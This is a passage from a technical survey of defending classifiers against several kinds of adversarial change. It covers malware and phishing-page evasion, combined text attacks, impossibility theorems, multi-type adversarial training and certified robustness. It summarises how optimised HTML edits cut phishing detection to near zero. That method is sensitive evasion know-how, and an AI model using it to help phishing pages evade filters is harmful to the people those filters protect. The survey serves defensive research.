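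The attack also had no limit on the number of changes. Against the ordinary network, the extended version changed an average of 2,600 of the 10,000 features, while another attack on the same network changed about 4.5. A threat model with an edit limit or a plausibility test would have excluded many of the larger changes.

*PAD* (2023) also trains detectors on a mixture of attacks, but it uses a new mixture and adds a learned measure of how far the altered apps depart from ordinary data. On two Android datasets, it reports accuracy above 83.45% under each of 27 attacks and an accuracy loss of less than 2.16% when there is no attack. The attacks and detectors differ from those of Li and Li, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from the new mixture.

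### Optimised edits to phishing pages

Montaruli and colleagues edited web pages directly instead of the features extracted from them. They designed 14 kinds of edit to a page's HTML and added two from earlier research. All 16 are meant to leave the page's appearance and function unchanged.

Repeating 11 of these edits has no further effect. The other five add hidden elements to the page, so repeating them can change the result further. The attack tries the 11 edits one at a time and keeps each one that lowers the detector's confidence that the page is phishing. Then, in each of five rounds, it tries all five repeatable edits and keeps the best one if it lowers the confidence further. This takes 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries.

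The number of possible combinations is much larger, at 516,096. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to include or leave out the 11 edits, multiplied by 252 ways to use the repeatable ones up to five times in total, if order doesn't matter. The search is fast because it never retries an edit that failed to help, but this also means it can miss edits that only work together.

The researchers attacked six detectors, built from three learning methods, each with and without features of the web address. The dataset had 5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing pages, and the test used 100 of the phishing pages. They measured detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

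| Attack | Phishing pages detected, depending on the detector |
|---|---|
| None | 72–97% |
| Earlier attacks that only add links | 33–96% |
| Optimised combination | 0% |

About 30 queries reduced detection to almost zero. After 11 queries, five of the six detectors caught fewer than half of the pages, and the sixth caught 53%.

Combinations of edits clearly defeated these detectors, but the comparison does not show how much combining them contributed. The earlier attacks used a single kind of edit and no feedback from the detector, while the new one used more kinds of edit, better-designed edits and up to 36 queries. To isolate the effect of mixing, the comparison would need a union baseline in which each of the 16 edits gets the same number of queries on its own.

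The results also depend on the detector's inputs. The edits leave the visible page unchanged, so they would not affect a detector that examines only a screenshot. In contrast, the restyled names and stretched logos on the phishing pages from the field do change what appears in a screenshot. Some of the HTML edits restore the original content when the page loads, so a detector that loaded each page before computing its features might undo them. Montaruli and colleagues did not test production detectors. The attacker also needs a confidence score after every query, which many services do not provide.

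Production detectors can also be vulnerable. Lei and colleagues evaded Google's phishing filter, then used in Chrome and Firefox, with every page they tried. Their attack removed and added page elements, and the altered pages also evaded a Bitdefender product in up to 81.25% of cases. These results are from 2020 and do not describe today's filters.

### Combining changes to text

Researchers usually divide attacks on text into character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks, and call combinations of these multi-level or hybrid. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) notes that character-level attacks often succeed but break grammar and are easy to defend against. Replacing words with synonyms usually keeps the grammar and most of the meaning. Preserving meaning is harder with sentence-level attacks, according to *Chain Association-based Attacking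 and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024).

TextBugger, a 2019 attack, combines the first two levels. It finds the words that most affect the model's output, then replaces characters with similar-looking ones or swaps words for others with similar meanings. One text can therefore contain both kinds of change, which makes the attack mixed if the threat model treats them as separate types. According to the summary by Pierazzi and colleagues, TextBugger limits the distance from the original text and checks plausibility with a user study, but does not explicitly consider preprocessing.

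The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes multi-level attacks as aiming to make changes less noticeable while raising the success rate. This is plausible, because an attacker can choose the least noticeable change that works for each word. But the description only gives the goal and doesn't measure how much better a combined attack performs than each type of change alone.

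A fair test would give every attack the same limit, such as four altered words per review, and compare the mixture with the union of character changes and word changes. Readers would check that the altered reviews keep their meaning. The tester should then repeat the test with spelling correction switched on. If a mixture needs two misspellings and two synonyms to succeed, correcting the misspellings may defeat it. Spelling correction doesn't change synonyms, so a synonym-only attack could do better than the mixture on a system that corrects spelling, even if it does worse on one that doesn't.

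Papers classify text attacks differently, so the names of the levels don't reliably show whether an attack mixes types. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) lists the HotFlip attack as hybrid, while the 2023 survey describes it as character-level. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) treats sentence-level attacks as a special case of word-level ones, so replacing a word with a synonym and adding a sentence would count as only one type. A threat model for text should therefore list the specific edits allowed, such as replacing a word from a fixed list of synonyms or adding a sentence, and state how many of each the attacker may make.

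## Estimating what it costs to defend against the wider threat model

A model trained to withstand several perturbation types is usually less robust to each one than a model trained for that type alone. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two types lost an average of four to five points of robust accuracy per type. Mixtures are harder to defend against. A network trained on mixtures of six perturbations was only 21.8% accurate against them, and its accuracy on clean images was about five points lower than a network trained on noise alone. Adding types can also slow training, by a factor of 20 in one comparison.

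### A case where no classifier can resist both types

Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that robustness to ℓ1 noise and robustness to ℓ∞ noise can be mutually exclusive. It uses the same kind of artificial data as their example of a non-linear classifier. Each example has one strong feature that matches the label, +1 or −1, 97.7% of the time, and 400 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. The sign of the weak features' sum also matches the label 97.7% of the time.

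The theorem gives the attacker an ℓ1 budget of 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of twice the weak features' mean, or 0.2 here. The ℓ1 attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would shift their sum, which averages 40, by only 2. The ℓ∞ attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, but can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which moves their mean from 0.1 to −0.1.

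| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% | 49.7% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No other classifier can average more than 50% either, however it combines the features.

1. Take inputs with label +1 and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the strong feature. It now equals −1 in 97.7% of cases, and the weak features still have a mean of 0.1.
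2. Take inputs with label −1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker add 0.2 to every weak feature. The strong feature still equals −1 in 97.7% of cases, and the weak features now have a mean of 0.1 as well.
3. The two groups of altered inputs have the same distribution but different labels. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the classifier's two error rates add up to 100%.
4. The same holds for the opposite pair, label −1 under ℓ1 noise and label +1 under ℓ∞ noise.
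5. The four error rates add up to 200%, so they average 50%. A better attack can only raise them.

Union accuracy never exceeds average accuracy, so it cannot be above 50% on these data either.

The result depends on the budgets. The non-linear classifier reached about 64% accuracy against a union of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations on the same data, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. That budget is too small to completely reverse the mean of the weak features, so the perturbed inputs from the two classes still differ slightly.

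Theorem 2 replaces ℓ1 noise with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier can resist them by ignoring all N positions, but then it has only weak features left, and ℓ∞ noise can reverse those. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it resists noise but fails when a shift hides that feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error rate is at least

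1/2 − O(1/√N).

The O means that the last term is at most some constant times 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of positions halves this bound on how much better than guessing a classifier can do. Shifts of up to 3 pixels allow 49 positions, which makes 1/√N about 0.14, but the formula doesn't specify the constant, so it isn't enough to calculate a percentage.

Both theorems concern a constructed distribution in which the two attacks target separate features. In a photograph of a dog, by contrast, no single pixel reveals the class. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorems explain how a conflict between perturbation types can arise, but experiments are needed to measure its size on real images.

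### The loss on real images

One way to measure the conflict is to compare a network trained on two perturbation types with two separate networks, each trained and tested on one type. The table makes this comparison for the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on whichever type was more damaging for each image. The averages for the separate networks on CIFAR-10 with rotation follow from other figures in their results.

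| Images and perturbation types | Lower score of the two separate networks | Union accuracy of the joint network | Average of the two separate networks | Average of the joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 76.8% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 68.6% | 64.1% |

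The 5 to 8 point gap in union accuracy slightly overstates the conflict between the two perturbation types. A joint network could match the accuracy of both separate networks and still have lower union accuracy if the two types fooled it on different images. Average accuracy does not have this problem, and it differs by 4.4 to 5.4 points.

At least some of this loss comes from the training method and need not be permanent. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they could fit both perturbation types but failed to carry the robustness over to new images. In Theorem 1, by contrast, no amount of training data would help. Tramèr and Boneh also point out a simple rule that their networks did not learn. Rotation leaves black areas at the edges of a CIFAR-10 image, so a system could check for them and pass the image to whichever separate network suits it. This would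 recover the full average accuracy, but not necessarily the best union accuracy, since an attacker might fool the check.

### Four ways to train on several types

Adversarial training needs an attacked version of each training image, and with several types there is a choice of which versions to use.

- Worst-case training, or MAX, runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss.
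- Average training, or AVG, also runs every attack but trains on all the results.
- MSD, the multi steepest descent attack, compares the norms at every step and trains on the single perturbation it ends with.
- Sampled training picks one attack at a time. SAT, by Madaan and colleagues, picks at random among all the types. Croce and Hein's E-AT picks between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, and favours the one that the network currently resists less well.

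With three norms, MAX and AVG need about three times as much computation for attacks as training on one norm, while sampled training needs about as much as training on one norm. E-AT can leave out ℓ2 because the usual ℓ2 ball lies inside the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls.

Maini and colleagues compared the first three methods in 2020. Croce and Hein later ran a comparison that included the sampled methods, and Jiang and Singh used those results as baselines for their own. All the networks in the table are small PreAct ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then union accuracy over three norms.

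| Training method | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 81.0% / 34.9% | 80.4% / 44.0% |
| AVG | 84.6% / 40.6% | 84.6% / 40.1% |
| MSD | 81.1% / 47.0% | 81.1% / 43.9% |
| SAT | – | 83.9% / 40.4% |
| E-AT | – | 82.2% / 42.4% |

In the 2020 results, MSD beats the better of the two simpler methods by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16.3 points on MNIST (58.4% against 42.1%). These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the later comparison, MAX does as well as MSD on CIFAR-10, and MSD's published 47.0% was probably too high, because newer ℓ1 attacks broke more images. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, since the later one used a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget (8/255 instead of 0.03) and different test attacks.

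The earlier MAX networks may simply have trained badly. Maini and colleagues searched many training settings on MNIST, and MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy in only about 10% of them, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40%. MSD's practical advantage may have been that it was easier to tune, so a low baseline score for MAX in a defence paper is weak evidence that the new method is better, unless the authors tuned both equally.

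In the later column, MAX and MSD have the highest union accuracy, while AVG and SAT keep 3 to 4 more points on clean images. E-AT falls in between and takes about a third as much compute as MAX, but its shortcut works only for some budgets. Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5 and kept the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets at 12 and 8/255. At those budgets, the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only about 0.61, so most of the larger ℓ2 attacks were unlike anything E-AT trained on. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX.

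### RAMP

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds two techniques to worst-case training. The first addresses the loss of robustness to one norm when a network learns to resist another. For each image, RAMP makes an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 version. If the network classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, RAMP penalises any difference between its outputs for the two versions.

The second technique is meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy. In every pass through the data, RAMP makes one update to the network from clean images and another from attacked images. For each layer, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates. If the cosine is positive, RAMP multiplies the clean update by it and mixes the result with the update from attacked images. With a cosine of 0.3, for instance, 30% of that layer's clean update goes into the mixture. If the cosine is zero or negative, RAMP discards the clean update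 for that layer.

With the standard budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy, compared with 44.0% and 80.4% for MAX. The 0.6-point difference in union accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs for both methods. With a weaker penalty, RAMP matched MAX's union accuracy and reached 82.1% clean accuracy. RAMP's gain over MAX is therefore more convincing in clean accuracy than in union accuracy.

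RAMP did better relative to E-AT when Jiang and Singh used both to adapt large networks that already resisted ℓ∞ noise.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CIFAR-10 network, with extra training data | E-AT | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| | RAMP | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet transformer | E-AT | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| | RAMP | 66.0% | 29.1% |

On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1, RAMP gained 5.7 points of union accuracy but lost 2.4 points both on clean images and under ℓ∞ noise alone. The clean updates add only about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch on a small network. RAMP as a whole takes more computation than E-AT because it runs two attacks per image, but less than MAX, which runs three.

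### Defences against many kinds of change

Running every attack becomes impractical when the list is long. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted networks to 21 types of attack, covering three norms and 18 other changes such as snow, blur and warping. Their method, CAS, uses one attack per step and treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best or try the others.

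CAS treats each attack type as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. The reward for choosing a type is the recent fall in the network's loss on that type, plus an estimate of how training on it has affected the loss on the others. CAS adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) for a type it has used m times in n steps, so that it returns to types it has rarely used. After 100 steps, the bonus is about 1.5 for a type used 4 times and about 0.6 for one used 25 times.

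The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs. Running times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Weighted average robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, trained on ℓ∞ noise | 82.9% | 33.5% | – |
| SAT | 84.6% | 51.4% | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 2,391 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 51.5% | 47,241 |
| PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting updates | 84.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 |
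| CAS | 85.3% | 51.8% | 2,408 |

Every method raised robust accuracy by about 18 points, and the results were within 0.7 points of each other. Choosing attacks at random did almost as well as running all 21 on every image, and took about 40 minutes instead of 13 hours. CAS had slightly higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was within the normal variation of the simpler sampled methods.

The robust score of 51.8% is an average, so it is not an improvement on RAMP's 44.6%, which is a union accuracy. Wang and colleagues' average gives each of the three norms six times the weight of each of the other changes. They also adjusted the sizes of those changes until the starting network usually scored between 20% and 60%, so a different starting network would have led to different budgets. The two papers use the same network type and norm budgets. Averaged over the three norms alone, RAMP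 trained from scratch scores 53.4% and CAS scores 52.9%, which suggests that they are about equally robust to noise. CAS has the higher clean accuracy, but it started from an already robust network.

#### Separating noise from colour changes

Averages can hide a severe conflict between noise and colour changes. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) illustrates this on CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ noise and ACE, an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture.

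| Defence | Accuracy under ℓ∞ noise | Accuracy under ACE |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG, another method for several types | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

They explain the conflict by looking at how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Suppose an image has just two values, and the model needs a gradient (g₁, g₂) with 3g₁ + 4g₂ of at least 10 to tell the classes apart. The smallest such gradient is (1.2, 1.6), which has an ℓ2 norm of 2. If colour changes affect only the first value, a model that ignores colour must have g₁ = 0, so g₂ has to be at least 2.5. Faint ℓ2 noise raises the loss in proportion to the norm of the gradient, so ignoring colour makes this noise 25% more damaging. The argument holds only for very small changes and a model that ignores colour completely, so it does not predict the losses in the table.

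TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict by treating noise and colour shifts separately. Noise mostly affects fine detail, while colour shifts affect broad areas, so they leave different traces in an image's frequency spectrum. TaFD sorts the attacks into six groups by these traces. A small classifier predicts the group for each incoming image, and the network processes the image with layers specialised for that group.

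Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ noise and 0.5 for ℓ2 noise, and mostly default settings for colour attacks. They report average robust accuracy up to 11.3 points above the strongest competitor. They describe the clean accuracy as "leading" in one place and "competitive" in another. For 75 epochs, training makes one attacked copy of each image per attack type, so the computation grows with the number of attack types, as it does for AVG.

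TaFD's balance still comes with low accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under noise is about half of RAMP's, and its union accuracy over the two attacks in the table cannot exceed 13.6%. The defence also assigns each image to a single group, but an image with both noise and a colour shift belongs to two. Accuracy under each attack alone does not show how TaFD would handle such an image.

### Training on mixtures

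A network trained only on single perturbation types defends poorly against mixtures, as Rowe and colleagues found for noise combined with rotation. Hsiung and colleagues therefore propose generalised adversarial training, which trains the network on images from their composite attack. It starts from a network that already resists ℓ∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable. During training, the attack always applies every component, even if an earlier one has already caused a misclassification.

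The table gives accuracy against the composite attack with a learned order, first without its noise component and then with all six components. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Images | Training | Clean | Five components | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixtures in random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixtures in learned order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
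| ImageNet | ℓ∞ noise | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | Mixtures in random order | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training on mixtures more than triples accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the five components other than noise, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.9 points. The total loss is 13 points from an ordinary network's 95.2% on clean images, and most of it comes from making the network robust to noise in the first place. With all six components, the defended network still fails on nearly four in five images. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, since the full ranges allow combinations that destroy much of the picture.

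Training on mixtures also lowers robustness to plain noise, which succeeded on 48.2% of images against one network trained on mixtures, compared with 38.6% against the network trained on noise. Someone who expects mostly single attacks could therefore make a system less secure by training it on mixtures. The 21.8% figure may also be too high, because the training and the test used the same search method.

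Hsiung and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks on eight graphics processors, which took 16 hours with random orders and 28 hours with learned ones. Learned orders added 3 points against the full attack but took 75% more computation. On ImageNet, they used only random orders, and training took about three days on 64 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours.

### Attacks left out of training

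No list of perturbation types is complete, so it matters whether training on several types also helps against types left out of training. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks that none of the networks had trained on: changes to a few pixels, fog, snow, stripe patterns, elastic warping and JPEG artefacts.

| Training | Average accuracy over the six attacks | Union accuracy over the six attacks |
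|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 noise | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 noise | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| MAX, three norms | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 50.9% | 26.1% |

Training on several norms raised union accuracy by 5 to 7 points over the best single norm, so it gives some protection, though uneven, against perturbation types outside the list. Under fog, RAMP scored 40.5%, compared with 48.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 noise. A network trained on ℓ1 noise scored 79.0% against changes to a few pixels, but such changes are not really new to it.

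The effect also depends on which perturbation type is used for training and which for testing. Wang and colleagues trained a network briefly on one type after another. Training on norm-bounded noise improved robustness to most of the semantic changes, but training on a semantic change reduced robustness to noise in most cases.

*MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), tests 16 defended models on nine attack types, including noise, spatial changes and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Many of the models had trained on only a few of these types. Average robustness had improved across defences, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. The worst case includes the highest strengths, so a model may do much better if attacks are limited to moderate strengths. Still, a good average over many attacks is not evidence that a model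 withstands all of them.

### Guarantees for unions and mixtures

A better attack could lower any of these accuracies. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving, for a given image, that no permitted perturbation changes the model's prediction. Such proofs succeed on far fewer images than adversarially trained models seem to classify correctly under attack, and Tramèr and Boneh expect this gap to widen when a defence must handle several perturbation types. Most certified defences handle only one type, but some handle several, such as Croce and Hein's method for small networks.

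To prove robustness against a union of perturbation types, it is enough to prove robustness to each type separately. If one proof covers ℓ1 noise and another covers ℓ∞ noise for the same network and image, an attacker who can choose between the two cannot succeed on that image. Both proofs must be for the same network, because a combination of two networks, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither.

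Proving robustness to mixtures of perturbations requires a stronger certificate. On a CIFAR-10 image, the sum of ℓ1 noise and ℓ∞ noise at their full budgets of 12 and 0.03 can have an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius at least that large to cover every such mixture, nearly eight times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Rotation followed by noise needs a different approach, since a rotation can change a picture by a large amount in every norm. One option is to certify the rotated pictures. Suppose the noise has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, and a tester picks a grid of angles fine enough that every permitted rotation of the picture is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from one on the grid. Any rotated and noisy picture is then at most 0.7 from a rotated picture on the grid. If the model classifies the picture correctly at every grid angle, with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.7, it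 is also correct for every permitted combination of rotation and noise.

Research on certified robustness extends beyond norms to semantic perturbations, as in the work by Mohapatra and colleagues that Hsiung and colleagues cite. With a grid, however, each added transformation multiplies the number of proofs. If the angles need 1,000 grid points and contrast needs 100, a single image requires 100,000 proofs.
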